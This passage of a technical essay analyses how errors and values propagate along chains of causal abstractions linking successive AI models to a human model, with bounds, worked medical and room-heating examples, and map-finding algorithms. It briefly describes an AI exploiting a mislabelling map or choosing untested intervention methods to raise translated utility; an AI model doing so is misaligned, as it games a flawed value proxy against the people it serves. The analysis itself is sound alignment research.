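Since m(x) is at least half of p(x) and half of q(x), neither ratio can exceed 2, so an outcome to which one model assigns almost no probability can no longer dominate the result. In the example, the two steps now have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and their combination has an error of 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42. These figures use natural logarithms. In base 2, the three errors are 0.24, 0.26 and 0.45, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

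The distance measures how easily one can tell two models apart. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether a temperature comes from M_2 or M_0, and a player who sees only the temperature must guess which model it came from. The squared distance, computed with base-2 logarithms, is the average number of bits of information the temperature gives about the coin flip, here about 0.2. A player who guesses M_0 at temperature 1 and M_2 at any higher temperature is right 69% of the time.

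The square root in the definition is essential. Without it, the three errors would be about 0.04, 0.05 and 0.14, and the error of the combination would again exceed the sum of the errors of the two steps.

### The proof that errors add at most

Rischel and Weichwald also specify how people carry out coarse interventions at the finer level. In the medical example, there are three ways to set pain to 2: inflammation and nerve signal can be 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0. For each intervention e on M_(k−1), an intervention kernel r_k gives the probability of each way of carrying it out in M_k. It therefore runs from coarse to fine, the opposite direction to the matching ω_k in the exact definitions. The choice of kernel affects the error. If total cholesterol only ever rises through a few similar diets, a model that contains only the total may predict heart disease well under a kernel limited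 to those diets, but its error is larger under a kernel that allows any diet.

The transformation error of link k is the largest Jensen-Shannon distance, over all interventions e on M_(k−1), between

P_(k−1)(e) and t_k(P_k(r_k(e))).

The left-hand distribution is the coarser model's prediction. The right-hand distribution comes from drawing a fine intervention from the kernel, performing it in M_k and translating the outcome.

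Proposition 2.12 of the paper states that the error of two links together is at most the sum of their separate errors. To prove it for the links from M_2 to M_1 and from M_1 to M_0, take any intervention e on M_0 and consider three distributions over the states of M_0:

- A = P_0(e), the human model's prediction
- B = t_1(P_1(r_1(e))), the translated prediction of M_1
- C = t_1(t_2(P_2(r_2(r_1(e))))), the translated prediction of M_2

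By definition, the distance from A to B is at most the older link's error. B and C both begin by drawing an intervention on M_1 from r_1(e), and both end by applying t_1. In between, B uses M_1's prediction and C uses M_2's prediction translated to M_1, and these differ by at most the newer link's error. The shared steps can't increase this difference, so the distance from B to C is also at most the newer link's error. The distance from A to C is at most the sum of these two distances, and therefore at most the sum of the two errors. Repeating the argument extends the bound to a chain of any length.

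The proof relies on two properties of the Jensen-Shannon distance. The first is the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two processes is at most the sum of their distances to any third. The second, which Rischel and Weichwald call compositionality, is that applying the same process before or after two others never increases the distance between them. In the guessing game, processing the temperature further can't add information about the coin. A player who doesn't know which fine intervention took place also can't do better than one who knows, and who faces the intervention that makes the models easiest to tell apart. The KL divergence has compositionality but doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

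Any other distance with both properties would also work, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With this distance, the total error is still at most the sum of the links' errors when each link's error is an average over interventions instead of a worst case, provided that the test of the newer link uses the interventions on M_1 that the older link's kernel produces, in the same proportions.

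One can extend the bound from the newest model to the world itself. In another version of the guessing game, a coin flip selects either a real measurement or one simulated by a model. If such experiments show that M_n is within distance ε of reality, then the human model is within ε plus the sum of the links' errors of reality, and nobody has to test it separately. This assumes that people measure the variables and carry out the interventions as the maps and kernels describe.

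The Jensen-Shannon distance never exceeds 1 in base 2, so with an error of 0.1 per link the bound is useless from the tenth link onwards. It also doesn't measure how far apart two outcomes are. If two models predict different levels of pain with certainty, their distance is 1 whether the levels differ by one point or by ten.

### Errors measured as distances between states

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start instead from a metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two states of a model. For pain and mobility, it could be the sum of the differences in points. The error a_k of link k is then the largest distance, over all contexts u and allowed interventions d, between

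t_k(M_k(u, d)) and M_(k−1)(g_k(u), ω_k(d)),

where g_k is the map between contexts that makes this largest distance as small as possible. An error of 0 means that the link is an exact tau-abstraction.

Rischel and Weichwald object that this requires people to decide how important the coarser model's variables are before they know whether those variables are any good. They add that anyone who knows what the model is for could test it on that task instead. The objection is weaker for a chain that ends in human values, because people can choose the metric on M_0 according to what matters to them, and the units of the models in between cancel.

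Beckers and colleagues prove two results about how such errors propagate. Suppose M_(k−1) is an exact abstraction of M_k. Changing the equations of M_(k−1) so that its predictions move by at most α gives the link an error of at most α (Proposition 5.1). Changing the equations of M_k instead, so that its predictions move by at most α, gives the link an error of at most α times the largest factor by which t_k multiplies the distance between an old prediction and the corresponding new one (Proposition 5.2). The order of approximating and abstracting matters because t_k can change the size of an error in the finer model but doesn't act on an error introduced in the coarser model. Their example is the ideal gas law, which physicists can reach by first assuming, falsely, that molecules collide without friction and then replacing the molecules' energies with a temperature. Whether the false assumption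 does any harm depends on how averaging changes the error it introduces.

The stretch factor L_k of a map is the most it can multiply the distance between any two states. In the medical example, with distances in whole points, t_1 has a stretch factor of 1, since moving pain from 3 to 4 can change wellbeing W from 1 to 0. If the scale has tenths of a point, moving from 3.0 to 3.1 can make the same change, so the factor is 10. On a continuous scale there is no finite factor, because pain levels on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close. A map with a sharp threshold can therefore turn an arbitrarily small error into a complete change in W.

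If the factors are finite, a bound for the whole chain follows. Take an intervention that every link carries, and let x_k be the prediction of M_k for it. Then

distance from x_0 to t_1(x_1) ≤ a_1,
distance from t_1(x_1) to t_1(t_2(x_2)) ≤ L_1 a_2.

The second line holds because x_1 and t_2(x_2) are at most a_2 apart, and t_1 multiplies this distance by at most L_1. By the triangle inequality, the human model's prediction is within a_1 + L_1 a_2 of the translated prediction of M_2. Continuing in the same way gives

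total error ≤ a_1 + L_1 a_2 + L_1 L_2 a_3 + ... + L_1 L_2 ... L_(n−1) a_n.

Suppose every link has an error of 0.01 and every map has the same stretch factor.

| Stretch factor | Bound for 10 links | Bound for 20 links | Contribution of the 10th link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 66.5 | 0.38 |

The newest link's error passes through all the older maps. If each map can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the tenth revision would have to be 38 times as accurate as the first to contribute the same amount of error. With a factor of 0.5, almost all the error comes from the first few links, so the original match between the AI's concepts and human ones needs the most care. Rischel and Weichwald note that their additive result also holds for distances based on a metric, provided that no map stretches distances, meaning every factor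 is at most 1.

Changing the units of a middle model doesn't affect the bound, so choosing units that make a stretch factor small doesn't improve a chain. For example, measuring distances in M_1 in units a tenth of the size makes a_2 ten times larger and L_1 ten times smaller, so L_1 a_2 stays the same. A small factor can also be a bad sign, because a map that sends every state to the same place has a factor of 0.

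The bound is often too loose because it assumes that every map stretches in the direction to which the next one is most sensitive. Suppose t_2 multiplies one variable by 10, and t_1 then drops that variable and leaves the others alone. The product L_1 L_2 is 10, but the combined map doesn't stretch anything by more than 1. Replacing each product with the stretch factor of the corresponding combined map gives a bound that is never worse. Someone has to re-examine the older maps together to do this, but they don't have to compare the newest model directly with the human one.

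Stretch factors can also matter within a single link. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) concerns abstractions whose state map consists of learned mechanisms. By its Theorem 4, if every mechanism has a finite stretch factor, the abstraction error is at most a constant times a score of the learned model. Such a result could supply the a_k in the chain bound without a search over all interventions, but the constant depends on the stretch factors and may be large.

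### Worst cases, averages and changing probabilities

The errors a_k above are worst cases over all contexts, which is very strict for links that fail rarely but badly. If M_0 predicts W = 1 for every treated patient, but treatment fails for those with damaged joints, the older link has a worst-case error of 1, the maximum. So every chain containing this link has a bound of at least 1, even if such patients are extremely rare.

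Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average version, which weights each context by its probability. If one treated patient in a hundred has damaged joints, the average error is 0.01. Averages obey the same chain bound, but only if they are all taken over the newest model's distribution over contexts, passed down through the maps g_k. An average measured years ago may refer to a very different population. If the proportion of treated patients with damaged joints later rises to 30%, the link contributes 0.3, though neither the human model nor the map has changed. In a chain of ten links with a stretch factor of 1 and measured errors of 0.01 each, this change raises the bound from 0.10 to 0.39.

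If errors are bounded, a change in the distribution raises the average error by at most the largest possible error times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. Here that distance is 0.29, which accounts for the whole rise from 0.01 to 0.30.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) requires a map to work for every distribution in a chosen set. This is stronger than exact transformation, which assumes one fixed distribution, and weaker than the uniform definition, which covers all distributions. In the paper's approximate version, the set contains all distributions within a certain radius of the observed one. The radius is a 2-Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If contexts with healthy and damaged joints are one unit apart, moving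 0.29 of the probability between them gives a distance of √0.29, or about 0.54. A guarantee with a smaller radius wouldn't cover the new population. Choosing the radius is difficult in a long chain, because somebody has to do it when a link is new, before anyone knows how much the world, or the AI's use of its model, will change.

A similar choice between worst case and average arises for interventions. Beckers and colleagues note that one could in principle set a room to 70°F by overheating one corner and freezing the rest. A worst case over all ways of carrying out the intervention includes this method, while an average weighted by how a heater with a fan actually behaves gives it almost no weight. The average is sensible for a heater, but a capable AI chooses its own methods and may prefer one that was very unlikely when people measured the error.

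Beckers and colleagues' remaining version is the probability of a large error. Suppose that, for a given intervention, link k is wrong by β_k or more with probability at most p_k. The probability that at least one link fails in this way is at most p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n, which is known as the union bound. In all other cases every error is below its β_k, so the total is below

β_1 + L_1 β_2 + L_1 L_2 β_3 + ... + L_1 L_2 ... L_(n−1) β_n.

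If each of ten links has probability p_k = 0.01 of a large error, the union bound puts the chance of a large error somewhere at no more than 10%. If the failures are independent, the chance is 9.6%, so independence hardly helps. If all the links fail in the same contexts, it is 1%. With a hundred links, the union bound reaches 100% and is useless, and even independent failures would affect 63% of cases. These probabilities must also be taken under the current distribution over contexts.

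### When errors cancel, and when they only seem small

The actual error can be smaller than the upper bound. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, show that it can even be zero. In their example, three models have the same variables, and the maps between them change nothing. The finest and coarsest models have the same mechanism, while the middle one differs. For instance, a treatment might work with probability 0.8 in M_2, 0.7 in M_1 and 0.8 in M_0. Both links then have an error, but the combined map has none.

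Counting on errors to cancel requires an assumption about their direction, which distances don't measure. Suppose the errors are positive or negative numbers that average zero and are uncorrelated, and the maps pass them on unchanged. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of links, so ten links with a typical error of 0.01 each give a total of about 0.03 instead of 0.10. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the total is about 0.07.

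A learning AI probably violates these assumptions. Suppose the human model overestimates a treatment's success rate as 1, and successive AI models revise this to 0.9, 0.85 and 0.83 as evidence comes in. The errors all have the same sign, so the total error of 0.17 is exactly their sum. Nothing cancels when revisions approach the truth steadily from one side. Cancellation is more likely when some revisions overshoot and later ones correct them.

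A small total error can also be misleading, because a model that predicts nothing has no error. Zennaro and colleagues describe a laboratory that translates a detailed lung cancer model into a simpler one, in which smoking affects a general health index, and finds an error of about 0.385. Translating the detailed model into one with only one possible state gives an error of 0. To detect this problem, they propose a second measure, interventional information loss. Computing it involves translating an intervention into the coarser model, making the prediction there, and translating the result back by spreading each coarse state's probability evenly over the fine states that map to it. The result is then compared with the finer model's own prediction. The information loss is never smaller than the ordinary error for the same intervention and variables, and the loss along a chain of abstractions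 is also at most the sum of the losses at each step.

This measure has the opposite weakness for chains that carry values. In the medical example, M_2 has 1,331 combinations of symptoms and the human model has only two levels of wellbeing, so the information loss will be large even if people don't care about any of the lost detail. A high loss may therefore be harmless, though a low one is good evidence that a chain keeps what matters.

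### Repairing an approximate link

Beckers and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.6 that one can always make an approximate link exact by changing the equations in its finer model if the map is constructive, meaning that each coarse variable has its own cluster of finer variables. An algorithm can find suitable equations in time polynomial in the number of interventions times the number of contexts.

For an AI's chain, however, this repair changes the wrong model. The algorithm works out what the coarser model predicts for each intervention, then gives the finer model equations that produce a matching state. In the medical example, the human model would become an exact abstraction because the AI's model would now make the same mistake, predicting that treatment helps patients with damaged joints. The theorem also doesn't limit how much the new finer model can differ from the old one.

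People would rather correct the coarser model, but this isn't always possible. In Example 5.4 of the paper, the finer model has three binary variables, where X_1 determines X_2, which determines X_3. The coarser model has a variable Y_1 for the pair (X_1, X_3) and a variable Y_2 for X_2. The map is constructive, and the allowed interventions set X_1 and X_3 either together or not at all. Setting the pair changes X_2, so Y_2 must depend on Y_1. Setting X_2 changes X_3, so Y_1 must also depend on Y_2. The framework doesn't allow such cycles, so no choice of equations for Y_1 and Y_2 makes the link exact. The problem is the grouping of the variables, which people could correct only by giving up the concept Y_1.

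For maps that aren't constructive, even changing the finer model can fail to give an exact fit. In Example 5.3, the coarser model records only whether A equals B and whether B equals C, and it predicts that both pairs always match. To fit it exactly, the finer model would need A to follow B whenever somebody sets B, and B to follow A whenever somebody sets A, which is again a circular dependency.

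### Successive steps inside one model

In the results so far, errors add from one model to the next, but they don't add in the same way along a chain of causes within a model. Zennaro and colleagues prove that a link can have zero error for the effect of X on Y and for the effect of Y on Z, yet have nonzero error for the effect of X on Z.

For example, an invented drug always raises a certain hormone, which is low without it. A symptom appears if a patient either takes the drug or has a high hormone level, but not both. Half of all patients take the drug. In the coarser model, the drug affects the hormone in the same way but has no direct effect on the symptom, which appears in half of all patients regardless of their hormone level.

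| Intervention | Outcome | Finer model | Coarser model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | Hormone | High | High |
| Set the hormone high or low | Symptom | In half of patients | In half of patients |
| Give the drug | Symptom | Never | In half of patients |

Setting the hormone directly breaks its connection with the drug, so the symptom appears in half of all patients in both models. Giving the drug keeps the connection, and the two effects on the symptom cancel in the finer model. The coarser model does not represent this cancellation. It is right about each single step but wrong about their combination, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.56 in base 2.

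Zennaro and colleagues prove a similar result for interventions on several variables. A coarser model can correctly predict the effect of setting each of two causes separately but mispredict the effect of setting both together.

People therefore can't check a link by testing each arrow of the coarser model separately. Rischel and Weichwald's error avoids the problem because it compares predictions for all the variables under interventions on every possible set of them. This takes a lot of computation, since one can choose a set of variables to change and a separate set to observe in 57,002 ways if the coarser model has 10 variables, and in about 3.5 billion ways if it has 20. Zennaro and colleagues also offer a test that takes much less computation and looks only at the effect of direct causes on each variable. In the drug example, this test would consist of exactly the two comparisons that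 show no error.

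## What the chain does to values: calculations

Abstraction error measures differences between predictions, but someone who leaves a decision to an AI needs to know how much the chain can change which action is ranked best. That depends on the translated utility, which is the human utility of a state after the chain has mapped it to the human model. Some of the results below come from published papers, which are named. The rest are original derivations, short enough to check by hand.

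### Translated utility along an exact chain

Let U_k be the translated utility on M_k, so that U_0 = U and U_k(x) = U_(k−1)(t_k(x)). Let V_k(d) be the expected translated utility of intervention d on M_k, which is the sum over all states x of P_k(d)(x) U_k(x). One can translate each state and then average the utilities, or translate the whole distribution and average in M_(k−1), with the same result. If link k is exact, the translated distribution is also what M_(k−1) predicts for the matching intervention, so

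V_k(d) = V_(k−1)(ω_k(d)).

Repeating this step down the chain gives V_n(d) = V_0(f), where f is the human model's counterpart of d. So a chain of exact refinements, however long, preserves the expected utilities of covered actions, and therefore their ranking.

This holds for the chosen maps, and other exact maps may give different values. It also means that two ways of carrying out the same human action always receive the same value, even if one causes harm that the human model has no variable for.

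The result is compatible with a theorem in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024), which studies agents that choose repeatedly among actions with unknown average rewards. The theorem shows that an exact abstraction need not send the best action in the finer model to the best action in the coarser one, but it allows each model its own reward scale. Suppose the outcomes poor, fair and good have rewards 0, 0.1 and 1 in the finer model, and 0, 0.9 and 1 in the coarser model. Action A always gives a fair outcome, while B gives a good one half the time and a poor one otherwise. A's average reward is 0.1 in the finer model and 0.9 in the coarser one, while B's is 0.5 in both. The best action is therefore B in the finer model and A in the coarser one, even though every probability and the order of the outcomes are the same in both. Translated utility avoids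 this because all the numbers come from the human utility function. If designers instead wrote a new reward scale for each model and preserved only the order of outcomes, the best action could change from one model to the next.

### How much utility an approximate chain can lose

Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1. Replacing one distribution over outcomes with another then changes expected utility by at most their total variation distance v. Sason (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures*, derives the smallest Jensen-Shannon divergence that two distributions at distance v can have. With natural logarithms, twice the divergence is at least v² + v⁴/6 + v⁶/15 and so on. Keeping only v² and converting to base 2 gives

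v ≤ √(2 ln 2) × Jensen-Shannon distance ≈ 1.18 × Jensen-Shannon distance.

The error of a chain is at most the sum of its links' errors, so the human model and M_n disagree about the expected utility of any human action by at most 1.18 times that sum. If each revision has an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.59 after ten revisions, and from the seventeenth it exceeds 1 and is useless. Keeping all of Sason's terms lowers the bound only slightly, to 0.57 after ten revisions, and it then reaches 1 at the twentieth.

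The bound is not very pessimistic. Ten successive revisions, each with a Jensen-Shannon distance of only 0.05, can together move the probability of W = 1 from about 22% to about 78% if they all move it in the same direction.

Now suppose somebody uses the human model to choose an action. Let δ be the largest disagreement about any action, b the action that looks best in the human model, and c the action that is best according to M_n. Then

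V_n(b) ≥ V_0(b) − δ ≥ V_0(c) − δ ≥ V_n(c) − 2δ.

Choosing b instead of c therefore loses at most 2δ, and the loss can come close to that. If δ = 0.1, b and c may have expected utilities of 0.61 and 0.60 in the human model but 0.51 and 0.70 in M_n, so choosing b loses 0.19. With an error of 0.05 per revision, 2δ exceeds 1 from the ninth revision, so the guarantee about choices becomes uninformative well before the one about expected utility.

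If the best action leads every other by more than 2δ, both models choose it. Zennaro and colleagues prove a similar result, which requires half the smallest gap between the best action and any worse one to be at least the abstraction error plus a term for the difference between the two reward scales. That term is zero for translated utility. They measure error with a Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen-Shannon distance because the Wasserstein distance directly limits the difference between average rewards.

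A small average error offers little protection when an AI searches through many actions. Suppose that all actions are equally good, but each has an independent 1% chance of looking better than it is. If the AI picks the best-looking of 500 actions, it picks an overrated one 99% of the time.

These bounds also don't distinguish a bad translation from a better prediction. As Rischel and Weichwald point out, a model can be closer to reality than the model it disagrees with. In the medical example, the error of 1 for treated patients with damaged joints comes from an improvement in the AI's beliefs, with no change in values.

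Worse, corrupting the map can remove this error. If t_1 lowered the mobility it requires from 5 to 3, the treated patient with damaged joints, whose mobility is 3, would also get W = 1. The typical patients would be translated as before, so all three rows of the earlier table would agree with the human model. The error would fall to zero because the meaning of wellbeing had changed to fit a false prediction. A procedure that chooses maps only by minimising abstraction error would select the corrupted map. To prevent this, people can judge W from descriptions of patients, without asking what treatment will do, and require the map to agree with those judgements.

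### Zero causal error and the wrong room

Zero error doesn't show that a map attaches value to the right thing, even when all the predictions are correct. Suppose a house has two identical rooms, A and B, each warm if its heater is on and cold otherwise. Somebody lives in A, and B is empty. Utility is 1 if A is warm and 0 if it is cold. In the AI's model, the rooms are labelled left and right, and the left room is in fact A.

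The correct map sends left to A and right to B. A swapped map sends left to B and right to A, for both heaters and temperatures. Under the swapped map, turning on the right heater corresponds to turning on heater A, and a warm right room corresponds to a warm room A. The square commutes for this and every other combination of heater settings, so both maps have zero error.

| Heater turned on | Occupied room | Utility under the correct map | Utility under the swapped map |
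|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | Warm | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | Cold | 0 | 1 |

An AI with the swapped map heats the empty room and loses the whole utility of 1. The bound of 2δ still holds, but it only limits differences in expected utility calculated with the map in use, even if that map picks out the wrong room.

Zennaro and colleagues give a version with one binary treatment and one binary outcome, where a map swaps the two values of both variables. The map has zero error but sends the best treatment to the worst. They consider this unlikely in real systems, where causal relations are usually less symmetric, and suggest requiring maps to preserve the order of rewards. That requirement would exclude a map that sends warm to cold, but not the swapped map of the rooms, which sends warm to warm.

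The same problem arises in any model with a symmetry, which is a relabelling of the model's states, contexts and interventions that changes none of its predictions. Such a relabelling is an exact link from the model to itself. Exact links compose, so the relabelling followed by the correct map is also exact. Any test that only compares predictions must give both maps the same score, and more data of the same kind can't separate them. Ten identical rooms allow 3,628,800 exact maps, of which only one in ten attaches the value to the occupied room. Deriving the matching of interventions from the map, as tau-abstraction does, doesn't help, because if the map swaps two rooms, the matching swaps their interventions too.

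An approximate symmetry is almost as dangerous as an exact one. If the two heaters work with probabilities 0.90 and 0.92, the swapped map has a Jensen-Shannon error of about 0.04, so a chain that allows errors of up to 0.05 would accept it.

Extra variables can rule out the swap if they behave differently in the two rooms. The occupant's breath raises the carbon dioxide level in room A. If both models include carbon dioxide, the swapped map puts this increase in the wrong room and so has an error. A second thermometer in each room would leave the symmetry intact.

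People can also specify which physical action counts as which intervention, for example by labelling the switch for heater A. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows why people need to do this in advance. In its opening dialogue, a researcher accepts an action as the intended intervention only if the result matches her prediction. Under this circular interpretation, every model that fits the passive observations is valid and no experiment can refute it. Similarly, if the AI identifies heater A's switch as whichever one gives the smallest error, no experiment with the heaters will reveal a swap.

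Labelled examples are a third remedy. If a person reports that A is warm when the left room is warm and the right room is cold, that one example is enough to reject the swapped map. An example in which both rooms are warm can't distinguish the two maps. For ten rooms, four examples are enough if each room has its own pattern of warm and cold across the four.

### Probabilistic maps flatten utility

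The maps so far send each state to one other state. A learned map may instead give probabilities, for instance if it infers a yes/no fact with a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) reviews how such noisy steps bring distributions closer together. A step that flips a yes/no fact with probability q multiplies the total variation distance between two distributions by |1−2q|, which is 0.9 for q = 0.05.

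After one such map, a patient who is well has an expected translated utility of 0.95, and a patient who is unwell has 0.05. After ten maps with independent errors, the figures are 0.67 and 0.33. The difference between them has shrunk from 1 before any maps to 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Information about the original fact shrinks even faster. By Polyanskiy and Wu's figures, each map passes on at most 81% of it, so at most 12% is left after ten.

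If only W matters, flattening leaves the ranking of actions unchanged because every difference shrinks by the same factor, but it does change trade-offs between W and other things. Suppose a treatment raises the probability of W = 1 by 0.5 and has a cost of 0.3, which the AI measures directly. The net benefit is 0.2 at first, but from the fifth revision the flattened benefit is less than 0.3 and the AI stops recommending the treatment. Flattening can also reverse which of two facts counts for more. Suppose one fact is worth 1 and each map gets it wrong 5% of the time, while another is worth 0.5 and each map gets it wrong 1% of the time. After ten revisions, the first counts for about 0.35 and the second for about 0.41.

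People who know the error rates can undo the flattening by dividing each difference by the factor that shrank it. With 5% errors and ten revisions, this means multiplying each difference by 2.9, which also multiplies any random error in the estimates by 2.9.

Shrinking has the benefit of also reducing errors from later links. Polyanskiy and Wu describe work by Boyen and Koller, who used this effect to show that the errors from repeatedly approximating a belief about a changing system need not grow without limit. Suppose each link also adds an error of 0.05 in total variation distance. If every map shrinks distances by a factor of 0.9, the total error never exceeds 0.5, however long the chain. But the difference between well and unwell patients also shrinks toward zero. From the eleventh revision, the bound on the accumulated error is larger than the difference the chain is supposed to carry.

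A deterministic map that mislabels 5% of states is worse in one respect than one that makes random errors. Random errors affect every state alike, so an AI can't exploit them by choosing one state over another. A deterministic map always labels certain unwell patients "well", which gives an AI that maximises translated utility a reason to produce those states.

### Revisions that merge what people value

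If a revision merges two old states with different utilities, no function of the new model's states can recover the original utility. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, study the corresponding problem for causal effects. In their example, an insurance claim has a 0.9 probability of approval under an expensive plan or a good cheap plan, but 0.1 under a bad cheap plan. A data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, so choosing a cheap plan no longer has a definite effect on approval.

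Adding a hidden variable that gives the probability of each cheap plan restores a definite prediction. Suppose 80% of customers with cheap plans have the good one at one insurer, and 20% do at another. Cheap plans then lead to approval 74% of the time at the first insurer and 26% at the second. The right probabilities depend on how someone carries out the action "choose a cheap plan", and the merged model alone doesn't determine them.

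The same applies to the earlier example in which a single score, mobility + 10 − pain, replaces pain and mobility. Scores up to 11 always mean W = 0, and scores from 17 always mean W = 1. In between, the score leaves W open. Seven combinations of whole numbers give a score of 14, and W is 1 for three of them. There are three ways to continue the chain:

- The AI can use a common finer model that contains both the new score and the old variables. It then evaluates W from pain and mobility as before.
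- A probabilistic map can assign each score a distribution over the old states. If all combinations are equally likely, a score of 14 gets a utility of 3/7, or 0.43.
- A fresh fit chooses the function of the score that best predicts W. If all 121 combinations of pain and mobility are equally likely, the best rule gives W = 1 for scores of 15 or more. It is wrong for nine combinations, or 7%.

| Patient | Score | Original utility | Common finer model | Probabilistic map | Fresh fit |
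|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain 2, mobility 6 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Pain 6, mobility 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Pain 5, mobility 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

Both substitutes for the finer model depend on which patients are typical, and the AI's own actions can change that. If it adopts a drug that improves mobility but not pain, most patients with a score of 14 may have pain 6 and mobility 10. Their actual utility is then 0, while the probabilistic map still gives 0.43.

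The common finer model is the only option that preserves the utility exactly, but the AI has to track that model's full state. D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, analyse networks in which two coarse models may have no direct map between them but share a finer neighbour. They call a network consistent if embedding any coarse model in a finer one and abstracting back returns the coarse model unchanged. Even in a consistent network, passing from one coarse model to another can lose information. Suppose the finer model contains two quantities, x and y. The old model keeps x, and the new one keeps only their average. If x = 10 and y = 0, the average is 5. Embedding that average in the finer model gives x = 5 and y = 5, so the old model receives x = 5 instead of 10.

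Keeping the full state also takes more resources as revisions accumulate. If each of ten revisions would have dropped one independent yes/no distinction, keeping all ten multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

### Composing, refitting or redefining

An AI that has reached M_n could obtain a utility function in three ways. It could compose the chain, fit a new map directly from M_n to the human model, or treat its last translated utility as the new definition of value and discard the human model.

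Suppose a patient with good mobility counts as "well" if their pain is at most 3, and each revision raises this threshold by 0.2. If pain is spread evenly from 0 to 10, each revision changes W for only 2% of these patients. After ten revisions, the composed chain has a threshold of 5 and misclassifies 20% of them. A direct fit accurate to within 0.2 has a threshold of at most 3.2 and misclassifies at most 2%.

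Redefinition also gives a threshold of 5, since it applies the same maps. With a chain, people can still compare the result with the original threshold, find the faulty links and recalculate the utility. Under redefinition, 5 is correct by definition, and the largest change anyone can measure is the latest 2%. The calculation doesn't determine whether people should ever accept such a redefinition, which is a question about values.

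The composed chain is itself a map from M_n to M_0, so the best direct map cannot have a larger error:

error of best direct map ≤ error of composed chain ≤ sum of the links' errors.

The first inequality requires a search over a set of maps that includes the composed one. The linear abstractions studied by D'Acunto and colleagues always meet this requirement, because composing two of them gives another of the same kind. But a neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent the composition of ten networks of the same size. If a direct fit has a larger error than the chain, either the set of candidate maps was too small or the search missed the best one.

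A smaller error doesn't necessarily mean a better translation of values. A direct fit might swap the rooms or lower the mobility threshold to 3. The chain has an advantage because most variables may pass unchanged from one model to the next. An AI that keeps the label "left room" on the same sensor through every revision never has to work out again which room the label refers to.

People can test for drift by applying both maps to outcomes that the AI expects and looking for differences in utility. In the pain example, with a direct fit at 3.2 and a chain at 5, they would find differences for 18% of patients with good mobility.

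If both maps match the AI's actions with human actions in the same way, the expected utilities they give to a covered action differ by at most 1.18 times the sum of their abstraction errors. A larger difference means they match the actions differently. In the rooms example, the correct and swapped maps both have zero error, but they disagree completely about the value of turning on the left heater.

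If the two maps disagree, the test doesn't show which one is wrong. They can also agree when both are wrong. If the chain and the direct fit were each matched to one of the two rooms at random, they would agree half the time, and half of those agreements would be on the empty room. The test works best when the two maps are based on different evidence, such as continuity of sensors for the chain and new human labels for the direct fit.

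### Two routes to the same model

The value an AI ends up with can also depend on the order in which it learned things. In a variant of the medical example, treated patients have pain 2 and mood 7, while untreated patients have pain 7 and mood 3. The human model again predicts W = 1 only with treatment.

One AI learns about pain first and defines W = 1 as pain of at most 3. Another learns about mood first and defines W = 1 as mood of at least 5. Both then reach the same final model, which contains pain and mood. Each translates back by dropping the variable it learned second. Every link is exact for the two available actions, treatment and no treatment, so neither AI has made a measurable error. Two new actions then become available.

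| Action | Pain | Mood | Utility if the AI learned about pain first | Utility if it learned about mood first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedative | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Counselling | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The two AIs make identical predictions and started from the same human values, but they rank these actions in opposite orders. The human model covers neither action, so it can't be used to settle the disagreement. On covered actions, two exact routes must agree as long as they match each action with the same human action. Differences between routes therefore appear when the AI takes an action the human model doesn't cover, or when a symmetry lets the routes match the same action with different human actions.

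Checking each link separately can't detect this problem. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) suggests a suitable test by defining two models as agreeing when their maps send them to the same more abstract value. Treated and untreated patients pass, because the pain model and the mood model give the same W. A sedated patient fails, because the pain model gives W = 1 and the mood model gives W = 0. An AI would need to keep both routes to find such cases before acting and ask people what they mean by wellbeing.

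## Algorithms that find the maps, tested on small models

A person could write all the maps used so far by hand, but an AI that keeps revising its model would need a procedure for finding each new one. Researchers have built several such procedures. The earliest also carries a utility function over from the old model to the new one.

### De Blanc's search between two models

De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. In model M_k, the matrix T_k^x gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and the matrix A_k gives the probability of each reading in each state. A revision may change the states, but the actions and readings stay the same. Keeping them fixed rules out swaps like the one between the two identical rooms, as long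 as the agent can tell the rooms apart by its own actions or sensors.

The algorithm looks for two maps at once. One, t_1, sends each new state to a probability distribution over the old states, and the other, b_1, goes from old states to new ones. Together they should let each model simulate the other:

1. To predict a step in the new model, translate the current state with t_1, take the step in the old model and translate the result back with b_1. So b_1 T_0^x t_1 should be close to T_1^x.
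2. In the other direction, t_1 T_1^x b_1 should be close to T_0^x.
3. The sensor readings should agree too, so A_0 t_1 should be close to A_1, and A_1 b_1 close to A_0.

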